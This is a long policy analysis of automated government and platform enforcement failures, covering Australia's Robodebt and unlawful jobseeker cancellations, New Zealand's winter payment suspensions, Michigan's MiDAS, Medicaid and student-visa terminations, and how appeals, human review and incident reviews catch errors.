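DEWR first contacted the 964 people on June 5, 2025, 11 months after the pause. Reviewers used the old records to judge whether an official who had used the discretion properly would still have cancelled each person's payment. If the records showed that officials had overlooked relevant information, DEWR paid compensation. Otherwise it invited the person to send more information.

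By December 1, 2025, 604 people had received A$872,964 in compensation. The average, about A$1,450, is close to four weeks of benefit at the lower current rates, so most people seem to have got back the lost benefit and little else. Anyone who had also paid late fees or borrowed money had to make a further claim. DEWR had not recommended compensation for about 310 people, and only 54 of them had sent more information.

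The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable, because the agencies had made the mistake but people had to search for evidence about events up to three years old. DEWR's reasoning has some logic, since its compensation scheme pays for actual harm and some cancellations might have happened anyway, but nobody can now know what an official would have decided. Repaying everyone would have cost about A$1.4 million, so there was little reason to put 964 people through individual reviews.

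The bill for the section 42AM cancellations could be much larger. A September 2025 Guardian analysis, which the Ombudsman cites, put the number of people whose payments were illegally cancelled at more than 300,000. In DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*, the head of the department replied that many of them may have lost nothing. Services contacted people up to four times before cancelling, and in earlier data a large majority of those who didn't respond reported having a job three months later.

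This is a reasonable point about the average case, since someone who has found work may well ignore letters about a benefit they no longer need. But the figure doesn't show when they found the job. If four in five of 300,000 people had work, it also gives little information about the 60,000 who did not.

The government provided money for compensation in December 2025. In October 2026, DEWR began sending invitations to claim, in batches, to the people most likely to qualify, according to its data. Others can apply without an invitation. This reaches more people than waiting for complaints, but they still have to apply, and by definition they did not respond to earlier letters.

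### The restart of October 2026

In August 2026, DEWR's new head, Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that two penalties would return on October 26 if testing succeeded. DEWR confirms that they returned on that date. The Australian Greens had criticised the plan in *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026), though suspensions under the restarted rules now come with a warning.

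A person who misses a requirement or refuses suitable work now has five business days to give a valid reason or to comply. If they do neither, the employment service can suspend the payment. If they don't get back in touch within four weeks of the notice, they may lose the benefit.

DEWR prepared sensibly for the restart. It corrected the date calculation and rewrote the notices, and employment services staff must complete training before they can use the penalty functions. DEWR also wiped everyone's recorded failures and lifted all active suspensions, which avoided a surge of penalties from old cases on the first day.

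Even so, DEWR restarted both penalties on the same day across all three of its employment programmes. In its account of the restart, DEWR promised monitoring by a new assurance team but mentioned neither a cap on cancellations nor an error rate that would halt them. It was still considering comments on its draft Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards that Parliament had required in 2022.

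Almost nothing is yet known about how well the restarted cancellations work, because someone who missed an appointment on October 26 could not have lost their benefit before about November 30. DEWR expects the remaining penalties to return in early 2027, with more human involvement in the decisions, so it has only a few months to learn from the first two.

### New Zealand: staff noticed within two days

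New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) began a new round of annual checks in March 2026. Each year it asks roughly 330,000 people to confirm their circumstances and suspends assistance to those who don't respond in time or don't provide the information it needs.

The Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs, started on April 28. MSD had meant it to continue for people on the state pension or a veteran's pension even if they missed the check, but nobody had written this exception into the law, so the payments stopped. On April 30, a staff member asked why, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*, an account of the ministry's own review.

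Staff, clients and MPs' offices raised more questions over the next three months. Each time, MSD answered that the system was working as the legislation intended, which was true of the law's wording but not its purpose. MSD dealt with the questions one by one, and senior leaders learned of the full problem only on August 13, when most of the winter had passed.

The Australian software did not comply with a law that Parliament had changed, whereas New Zealand's complied with a law that officials had got wrong. Testing the New Zealand software for legal compliance would therefore have found nothing. Staff noticed the error because they knew what the payment was for.

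MSD first counted 14,862 people who had wrongly lost winter payments. It then found two groups it had missed, which brought the total to 16,270, according to its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). An individual could be owed up to NZ$301, and a couple or individual with a dependent child up to NZ$468.

The checks also caused a second failure. MSD had expected a third of the people who responded to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did. About 46% of the forms came in online, fewer than expected. A software update had meanwhile disrupted the emails that told people they had a new letter, and some of those people contacted the ministry for help.

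Replies piled up, and some people lost payments because staff had not yet processed forms that had arrived on time. This affected 2,460 people on a main benefit, who were owed NZ$390 on average, and 11,990 people on supplementary assistance such as help with housing costs, who were owed NZ$140. Some people were in both groups. Others got their assistance back before the next payday and lost nothing.

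MSD could have avoided these suspensions with a rule that the deadline stops running when a reply arrives, whether or not anyone has read it. A trial with a few hundred randomly chosen people would also have shown that the forecast was wrong and that MSD needed far more staff.

Staff had to check about 51,000 client files one by one because the ministry's reports could not show who had lost money through its delays in clearing the backlog. At ten minutes a file, that is about 8,500 hours of work, or a year's work for five full-time officials. Most of it would have been unnecessary if the database had recorded the reason for each suspension and the date of any reply.

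By September 10, MSD had cleared the backlog, restored people's entitlements and paid the arrears. It also apologised. But New Zealand's Social Security Act provides no compensation for a wrongful suspension, so a pensioner who paid a late fee or went without heating in June got only the missing payment. The annual checks continued, and MSD had completed about 137,000 of them by September 10.

### Medicaid: an order from above

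The American Medicaid failure of 2023, when many states checked whole households instead of each person, was larger than any of these.

On August 30, 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees the programme, wrote to every state, telling them to look for the error and report back within two weeks. States that found it had to stop removing the affected people for missing paperwork, restore coverage to those they had already removed, and correct their systems. By September 21, 29 states and the District of Columbia had reported the problem, and the federal health department expected nearly 500,000 people to regain coverage. The GAO later estimated the number at 420,000.

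The regulator was outside the state agencies that ran the checks but had authority over them. Congress had allowed it to suspend such removals and fine a state up to $100,000 a day if the state did not carry out a plan to correct its violations. It could also see reports from all the states at once, whereas an official in one state might have taken the fault for a local problem.

The order was narrow. States kept checking eligibility and removing other people, including some who had only failed to return a form. This limited the disruption from the halt, but it protected only people affected by the one error that federal officials had identified. The order also came late. A child who lost coverage in April 2023 could have gone without it for most of the year. Reinstatement may pay some old medical bills, but it can't provide a check-up that a parent cancelled while the child had no coverage.

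### Student records: stopped by the courts

In the spring of 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI index of criminal records. In April, an ICE official told a federal court in Washington that around 6,400 names had matched. ICE then terminated thousands of students' records in SEVIS, the database that schools and the government use to track foreign students. The American Immigration Lawyers Association reported more than 4,700 terminations since January.

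A match did not mean that a student had committed a crime. Akshar Patel, a student in Texas whose case led to the testimony, had once been charged with reckless driving, but a court dismissed the charge. His name was on a list of 734 students. Within a day of receiving the list, an official gave instructions to terminate them all, which left little time to look at anyone's case.

Universities found many of the terminations themselves when they checked the database. They told their students and warned them that they might have to stop working, stop studying or leave the country. Government lawyers later argued in court that ending a SEVIS record did not by itself end a person's legal status. If they were right, the government had left thousands of people to believe that they were in the country illegally.

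Students began suing in early April. A judge in New Hampshire ordered the government to restore one student's record on April 9, and judges elsewhere issued dozens of similar orders. On April 25, government lawyers told the courts that ICE would reactivate the records while it wrote a policy on terminations, and that it would not terminate them again based only on the criminal-records match. On May 22, a federal judge in California barred the government from arresting the affected students or undoing the reactivations while the case before him continued.

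ICE reactivated the records in bulk, so students who had not sued also benefited. But reactivation did not bring back a visa that the State Department had revoked, and students who had already left the country could not easily return. ICE had given up its earlier ground for terminating records, but within days of the reversal it issued guidance that allowed it to terminate a record after a visa revocation.

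### Do insiders or outsiders stop systems sooner?

Staff in New Zealand noticed a problem within two days, the fastest known detection in these cases, but they could not stop the suspensions. Enforcement stopped fastest in the student cases, where outsiders could get a court order. This suggests that the authority to halt a system may matter more than whether a person works inside the agency.

The difference between the cases also has other explanations. Terminating a student's record is abrupt and can lead to deportation, which makes it easier to persuade a judge to act within days. Many of the students also had help from universities and lawyers. A pensioner missing a few dollars of heating money each week is unlikely to go to court, and a jobseeker without a lawyer may not suspect that the cancellation was unlawful.

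Australia is hard to classify because outsiders working for the department spotted the legal problem, but the department's own head ordered the pause. DEWR's staff also fixed two software errors within about two months of finding them. Insiders can therefore act quickly when they understand the harm and don't have to admit that the whole penalty is unlawful.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a broader study published by the foundation Carnegie UK, gives some support to the idea that outsiders are important. It identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Eighteen of these cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition. Governments stopped 31 of the other 43 systems only after putting them into use, and 12 during development or after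 a trial.

The most common reason, in 31 of the 61 cases, was that officials or politicians doubted that the system worked. Criticism or protest by civil society groups played a part in 26 cases, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Most cases had more than one cause, about 2.4 on average, and one cause may lead to another. For example, a journalist's questions may make an official doubt that a system works. The figures therefore can't show which cause was decisive.

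Outside pressure was more prominent once a system was running. Among the 31 systems already in use, 17 cancellations involved critical media coverage, and 18 followed a government review or a legal challenge. But Redden and colleagues note that Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS both continued for years despite reviews, press coverage and campaigns.

The study probably understates how often insiders stop systems, especially before launch, because the researchers found their cases by asking experts and searching public documents and media reports. A system that journalists had exposed was easier to find this way than one that a manager had quietly switched off after a bad test. The study also counts the reasons systems were stopped, not the days it took to stop them. More than half of its cases concern policing and justice, and a ban on facial recognition is quite different from a halt to benefit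 suspensions.

The four cases here all became known because they went wrong on a large scale, so they can't show how often a caseworker's complaint gets a problem fixed the next morning. They do show that an early internal warning is not enough. New Zealand's ministry had one within two days, but more than 16,000 people still lost their winter payments.

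## Do appeals and human review correct the errors afterwards?

Acting before a case is decided is defensible only if someone later finds and reverses the mistakes. Most systems rely on appeals for this, and some also have an employee check the software's results. Michigan and Australia relied on appeals in the 2010s, but very few of the people wrongly accused in either place appealed.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

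Michigan built MiDAS after a deep recession. Its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to the University of Michigan (2024). A contractor also recommended automation because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which they thought was too harsh. When the agency adopted the system, it laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, as Gilman recounts.

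The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how a case moved through the system.

1. The software compared people's benefit claims with the quarterly wages their employers had reported. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who worked for five weeks, lost the job and honestly claimed benefits for the other eight would seem to have been earning throughout.
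2. The software sent the person a questionnaire. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. Anyone who chose "I needed the money" had committed fraud as far as the software was concerned, even if they had just denied any intent.
3. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they didn't, the software recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency.
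4. The software issued notices demanding repayment, with interest and a penalty. For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the sum.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

The third step caused much of the harm. Federal monitors found that most of the fraud cases they reviewed had gone through automatically because the person had not returned the questionnaire.

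People had many innocent reasons for not replying. The software checked claims going back six years, so it wrote to people who had long since stopped claiming. Those who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email that did not mention fraud. The agency sent letters to everyone else's last known address, even when earlier mail to that address had been returned. The eventual fraud notice did not explain why the agency thought the person had acted intentionally. Callers were unlikely to get through, since the agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered, according to Gilman.

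But some people did have a chance to respond. The agency demanded $7,095 from Patti Jo Cahoo, plus a penalty of $28,380. She said she had learned of the accusation only months later, when she filed for bankruptcy, but someone had opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she conceded that the documents were there. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors whom she and three others had sued. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* shows that the court ruled this way because the four had received notices and could have appealed months or years before the state took any money. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

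### What Michigan found when it looked

In August 2017, Michigan finished reviewing the fraud findings from the system's 22 months of operation. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the totals.

| How the agency had handled the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved on appeal | 4,955 | Not part of the review |
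| No appeal, decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| No appeal, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

People had appealed only about 7% of the cases. WKAR (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 of the rest, or 70%, and set out to refund $20.8 million. The agency therefore reversed nearly nine times as many findings without an appeal as people had appealed in total.

The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it that December, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying count, 20,965 of 22,427 findings. The complete review's figure of 70%, though still high, is a better guide to the whole system.

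A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which breaks down the reversals partway through the review, makes this less certain. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a method that federal officials had since disallowed. Reviewers dropped these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many would not do. Many of the people cleared this way may have been honest, but the agency had established only that it couldn't prove fraud. Only 5% of the reversals involved a finding that there was no overpayment.

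Some of the evidence used in reversals had already been available to staff. In 15% of reversals, staff obtained new information by contacting the person, and in another 7.5% they used information that had arrived after the original decision and was already in the file.

Gilman argues that the few appeals that took place should have alerted the agency by 2014. One judge wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Instead, the agency's managers complained about the critical judges to a senior official in the hearing system, who pressured the judges. The automated findings continued until August 2015.

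### How averaging creates a debt

Australia's Robodebt used the same shortcut as Michigan, but over a year instead of a quarter. The welfare agency, Centrelink, paid benefits every fortnight based on what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's earnings figures covered much longer periods. Robodebt spread those earnings evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

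Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work to study. From January to June she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$300 in a fortnight. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
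|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | Nothing |
| What the software assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit the software calculated | None | A$150 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$350 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$4,550 in total. A 10% "recovery fee" brings the demand to A$5,005.

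Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had been in much the same position. She had worked full-time for half the year and then claimed a student benefit. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that, among people with earnings, no more than about 10% of those on any of the main benefits had a stable income over the year, and fewer than 3% of those on youth payments did. Averaging was therefore wrong for almost everyone whose earnings it was meant to check.

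Centrelink's software overstated some debts, but other people owed more than it calculated. Glenn (2017), then Australia's acting ombudsman, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the department had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low. He described five people whose debts fell from a combined A$16,211 to A$1,210 once officials had better information. All five had complained to the ombudsman, so their cases can't show how large the average mistake was, but they do show that payslips could correct an overstated debt.

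Getting officials to use the payslips was harder. One of the five, Ms D, had payslips, a diary of her hours and a tax return, but couldn't work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings online. The system put her debt at A$2,203. She asked for a reassessment and, by her account, got a text message at 2 a.m. the next day saying the decision stood. After she took her payslips to an office and asked again, a specialist cut the debt to A$332.

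### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

Before Robodebt, data matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious. They asked each person for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. They could average someone's income only after trying every other way to find out what the person had earned.

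The new system saved time by requiring the person, rather than the employer, to produce the evidence, sometimes for a job they had left five years earlier. If they didn't, the software averaged their income. The department released about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and began the full rollout that September. It was soon making 20,000 checks a week, as SBS's *Welfare crackdown nets $4.5m a day* reported at the time. That is about 52 times the old pace. The department expected 783,000 checks in the 2016–17 financial year, an average of 15,000 a week.

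The letters asked people to explain a discrepancy and did not yet claim a debt. About a fifth of the people contacted turned out to owe nothing. Glenn thought it wrong to call this an error rate, because asking for an explanation is reasonable. That is fair for people who answered, but if someone didn't, the discrepancy was soon treated as a debt.

The department had tested the approach on about 2,600 people in 2015. Only 2% appealed, which the department noted was below the normal rate. Of the eight appeals that officials had finished reviewing, seven led to a change, mostly because of slight miscalculations. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but the low appeal rate was no reason for confidence, since 60% of people had not responded to the first letter.

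### Why the government could keep losing

People could challenge a debt within the department and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for free. Carney (2026) calculates in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that only about one in 2,000 of Robodebt's 794,000 false debts reached the tribunal.

People who reached the tribunal often won. Between 2016 and 2022, it questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114 (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). But each ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so someone who received a demand in 2018 had no way to learn that hundreds of others had already successfully challenged the same calculation.

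Carney made one of these rulings as a tribunal member in March 2017. He ordered the department to answer questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaging could not prove a debt. The department then decided that it had no grounds to challenge his ruling, and continued averaging.

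An appeal by the department would have gone to the tribunal's second level, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018, the department received an internal recommendation not to bring one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department defended its approach by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected averaging. In later cases, it did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling, although its duties as a government litigant required it to.

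The rulings did not reach the top of the organisation either. A manager responsible for appeals told the public inquiry that she had not read Carney's decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said her branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. Even if that is true, somebody could have counted how many rejected averaging. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), the inquiry found that the responsible departments had no system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions or raising important ones with senior officials.

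The government conceded only in Amato's case, in open court, 32 months after Carney's ruling. A new tribunal has since replaced the old one and must publish its significant decisions. That removes one way of hiding a defeat, but it doesn't help if nobody appeals. Carney notes that the tribunal system also failed to detect the unlawful cancellation of jobseekers' payments from 2022.

### Redress on platforms

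The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, is meant to make appeals easier to bring. Suppose a woman sells second-hand furniture on a platform, and the platform closes her account because its software flagged it as possible fraud.

The platform must send her a statement of reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule she allegedly broke, whether automation played a part, and how she can challenge the decision. A Michigan claimant would have learned much more from such a statement than from the notices MiDAS sent. But platforms don't have to give reasons for acting against deceptive commercial material sent in bulk, so a trader whom the software mistakes for a spammer may never get any.

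She then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and the platform can't rely on automation alone. If the platform rejects her complaint, she can go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs her little or nothing, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. The platform must take part in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision. She can also go to court at any point.

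The DSA also requires a platform to act if a rival keeps sending baseless reports about a seller's listings. It must warn the rival and then stop processing their reports for a reasonable time. It must do the same to users who keep making baseless complaints, and it must suspend those who often post clearly illegal content. The rule on false reports is easier to apply than the American law on copyright notices, because nobody has to prove what the sender knew. But it covers only people who frequently send clearly unfounded reports, so it doesn't penalize someone who sends a single plausible report they know is false.

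Appealing does not put the closure on hold, so a seller who follows every step correctly can still have no shop for three months or more. Small platforms are also exempt from the rules on complaints, outside dispute settlement and misuse.

### How often platforms reverse themselves

According to European Commission figures from early 2026, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions since 2024. Platforms reversed roughly 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Many of these mistakes would probably have stood if users had no simple way to complain.

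Far fewer people go on to an outside dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. This figure can't be read as the platforms' overall error rate, because the people who pursue a dispute this far probably include many with strong cases, and the platform has usually already corrected its most obvious mistakes.

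Some of these victories also have little to do with the merits. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, but many of these were default rulings, made because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Ruling against a silent platform is a much better rule than Michigan's, which counted silence against the person accused, because the platform has the evidence and the means to reply. The rule also makes the reversal rate a poor measure of how often the platform was wrong.

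Closing an account is usually more serious than removing a post, because the owner can lose customers and years of messages and photographs at once. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, took its first case on permanent account bans in January 2026. Meta had banned a widely followed Instagram user over posts that included threats against a journalist and anti-gay slurs. The account did not have enough recorded violations for an automatic ban, so Meta's staff made the decision.

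The board asked for public comments on how to treat people fairly when a platform bans them. Its case was an unusual one for studying mistaken bans, because Meta chose to refer it, people had looked closely at the account, and nobody seems to have confused its owner with someone else. A furniture seller wrongly flagged by software as a scammer needs different protection, starting with a person to look at her account.

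### Do human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Laws that promise human review depend on the reviewer noticing when the software is wrong. Michigan's figures give some reason to doubt that this will happen. The later review overturned 44% of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled, compared with 85% of those decided by computer. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap doesn't measure how much the investigators helped.

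Human involvement could also be as slight as a staff member clicking to confirm that no questionnaire had arrived, or deciding a case using the same rules as the software. The agency once estimated that only 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been fully automatic, yet its 2017 review counted 64% of the unappealed cases as decided by computer. The two figures must use different definitions, and an agency that wants to claim human oversight can choose the definition that counts fewer cases as automatic.

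Experiments can separate the reviewer's influence from the difficulty of the cases. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
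|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced readers missed more than half of the mistakes. A benefits officer looking at a bank statement has an easier task in some ways, but has less training and probably less time.

In another experiment, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This is more worrying for mass enforcement, because discrimination is a pattern across many cases, and a reviewer who sees them one at a time may have no way to spot it. Reviewers may also have no way to spot errors caused by averaging, as in Robodebt, where each calculation looked reasonable on its own.

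*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, some of them civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more inclined to follow negative advice about someone from an ethnic minority. This pattern did not recur among the civil servants, who were tested after a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud. Reviewers might therefore be no more sceptical of a confident colleague than of software.

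Changing what reviewers see and do would probably help more. Officials could examine the evidence and reach a view before learning the software's conclusion. The agency could also mix cases it knows were wrongly flagged into each reviewer's work and count how many they catch. If reviewers caught half of the 19,800 wrongful flags in the original example, 9,900 eligible people would still lose their payments, and their records would state that a human had checked the case.

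### What a reversal rate can show

Suppose a platform closes 100,000 accounts, 2% of the owners appeal, and 30% of those win. The platform has acknowledged 600 mistakes, or 0.6% of all closures. As with a breaker that relies on appeals, neither 0.6% nor 30% reliably measures the true error rate, because nobody has examined the other 98,000 closures.

If *a* is the share of people who appeal and *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and if the appeals were decided correctly, the true error rate lies somewhere between

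*ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*).

In this example, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 98.6%. Checking a random sample of the accounts whose owners did not appeal would quickly narrow that range. If 10% of those closures were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 10.4%, and about 9,800 people who never appealed would still have wrongly closed accounts.

Even this assumes that reviewers get appeals right. The tribunal members who accepted averaging upheld debts that had no legal basis, and the overnight reassessment of Ms D's debt confirmed a figure that was more than six times too high. A change in the reversal rate is also hard to interpret. The rate may fall because the software has improved, because reviewers have become stricter, or because people with good cases have given up.

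The reasons for reversals are often more useful than the reversal rate. In Michigan, 72% of the reversals in the interim breakdown had the same cause. All 431 rulings that questioned Robodebt's debts also shared a single cause. A few successful appeals with the same cause are enough reason to stop enforcement and look for everyone else affected by the same fault, including people who never replied.

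## Do incident reviews and new rules put the controls in place?

An agency that halts its software after a few successful appeals still needs an incident review to find out what went wrong and who else was harmed. Most of the failures described so far led to at least one review, but few of those reviews led to a cap, a kill switch or a penalty that would limit the next failure.

### How a review works

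In a hypothetical case, an agency's software starts to mishandle joint accounts and wrongly suspends 10 people each working day. The first complaint arrives on day 12. An official recognises the pattern on day 40, and the agency stops the suspensions on day 45. A sound review would then take five steps.

1. Fix the timeline. Reviewers date each event from logs and emails, since people often misremember what they knew before a failure. They then count the harm in each interval: 120 wrongful suspensions before the first complaint, 280 more before anyone saw the pattern, and another 50 before the stop. A better kill switch could have spared at most 50 people, while random audits might have spared several hundred.
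2. Find the cause. Reviewers correct the suspected fault in a copy of the software and run the old cases again. If some wrongful flags remain, there is another fault to find. They also ask why nobody caught the mistake before launch.
3. Identify everyone affected. Anyone whose result changes in the second run goes on a list, whether or not they complained.
4. Repair the harm. The agency pays the people on the list without waiting for claims, and corrects their records.
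5. Set conditions for restarting. The agency writes them down before it knows whether the system meets them, and someone outside the enforcement team checks the results.

The agency also needs to check that the list is complete. Suppose it suspended 10,000 people in those 45 days and the list names 450 of them. If reviewers examine a random 300 of the other 9,550 and find no more victims of the fault, they can be 95% confident that the fault affected fewer than about 1% of that group, or about 95 people. New Zealand's ministry at first missed two groups of people who had lost winter payments, and a sample like this might have revealed them.

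A second run is impossible if the right answer depended on a judgement that nobody made, as with Australia's unlawful cancellations.

### Should a review assign blame?

Reviewers depend on staff to tell them what happened. Under the international rules on aviation accident investigation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. US law keeps crash investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages. Google's engineers write "blameless" reports on their outages, assuming that everyone meant well and acted on the information they had.

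This approach suits a benefits office, where junior staff often notice a fault first. The New Zealand employee who asked within two days about the winter payments might have kept quiet if asking could have led to a colleague's disciplinary hearing.

But the assumption of good intentions can be false. Australia's welfare department did not tell the tribunal about an earlier ruling against Robodebt, and reviewers who never asked who made that choice would miss part of the cause.

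The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel people to give evidence, took a middle course between protecting witnesses and assigning blame. Australian law generally stops courts from using a witness's answers to such an inquiry against that witness. The inquiry still criticised individuals by name and put its referrals for possible prosecution or discipline in a sealed chapter. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not punish those who had left.

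An agency could use the timeline to decide which approach applies. For the period before anyone recognised the fault, reviewers would ask what the system lacked, and staff who reported their own mistakes would be safe from discipline. For the period afterwards, reviewers would ask who could have stopped the system and why they didn't. The second approach would apply to only the last five days of the joint-account case, but probably to more than a third of the Australian cancellations.

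Managers might respond by avoiding written warnings. An automatic, dated log of staff queries and complaints would make that harder.

### What Australia did with Robodebt's lessons

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. In a passage the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, it called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, and criticised careless design and the suppression of concerns.

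It made two main recommendations on automation. First, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. Under this framework, people would have a clear route to a review and a plain-language explanation of how the system works, and agencies would make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Second, the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

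Neither recommendation includes a cap, a kill switch or a penalty. Publishing the rules might still have ended Robodebt sooner, because an outside expert could have spotted the flaw in income averaging. An audit body could have found the same flaw, but someone else would have had to stop the debts.

The legal framework has been slow to arrive. The Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, made a submission to a government consultation in January 2025. More than a year later, the independent MP Chaney (2026) complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* that nothing had changed. Chaney warned that the government was introducing new automated tools in aged care and disability support that gave staff little power to override the results.

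In July 2026, the Australian government was considering a framework for automated decision-making as part of its work on AI safety (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities*). The Attorney-General is to lead the work on regulation, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

Employment services already had a safeguard, at least in law. In 2022, Parliament required the head of DEWR, the employment department, to make a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. ACOSS (2022) describes this requirement as one of several amendments to the government's bill, along with a month free of penalties for people moving to the new employment services.

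DEWR drafted a framework and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023. After the Royal Commission reported, the head of the department postponed the framework so that it would match the government's wider work on automation. The inquiry therefore helped to delay a safeguard while DEWR's software continued to cancel benefits unlawfully.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the delay of more than three years unreasonable, since DEWR could have made a framework and revised it later. That criticism is fair, but a framework might not have prevented the cancellations, because a general duty to act lawfully doesn't help much when officials believe they already are.

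### The draft Digital Protections Framework

DEWR published a draft framework on August 31, 2026 and took comments until September 28. According to its consultation notice, the draft is principles-based and covers all federal employment services programmes. A public register, updated each year, would support monitoring and reporting. DEWR aims to bring the framework into force in 2027, about five years after Parliament asked for it.

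Neither the headings Parliament set nor DEWR's description of the draft mentions a rate limit, a kill switch or a penalty. The register could help outsiders spot a fault, but at the pace of the earlier unlawful cancellations, around 440 people could lose their benefit in the year between updates.

The heading on natural justice may be the most useful, because natural justice in Australian law generally includes a chance to respond before an adverse decision. A clause that kept payments going by default until an official had considered the response would put that principle into practice.

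DEWR restarted two penalties in October without waiting for the framework, and the others may also return before it takes effect. Duggan, the head of DEWR, had promised to resume penalties only once satisfied that the processes and IT systems would work as intended and within the law. The Ombudsman had recommended a similar condition for resuming cancellations over persistent failures, which remain paused. A condition that depends on one official's satisfaction is hard for anyone else to check. Days before the restart, advocates complained that the government had not shown how it had dealt with unfair and unlawful decisions (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). DEWR could have answered them by publishing the pass mark for its tests and the results.

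Some of the Ombudsman's other recommendations rely on staff remembering what they have learned. One is annual training in administrative law. Another is a "placemat", a summary of who is responsible for what, for everyone involved in drafting legislation. These are modest remedies for a failure in which policy staff and lawyers each assumed the other group understood the change.

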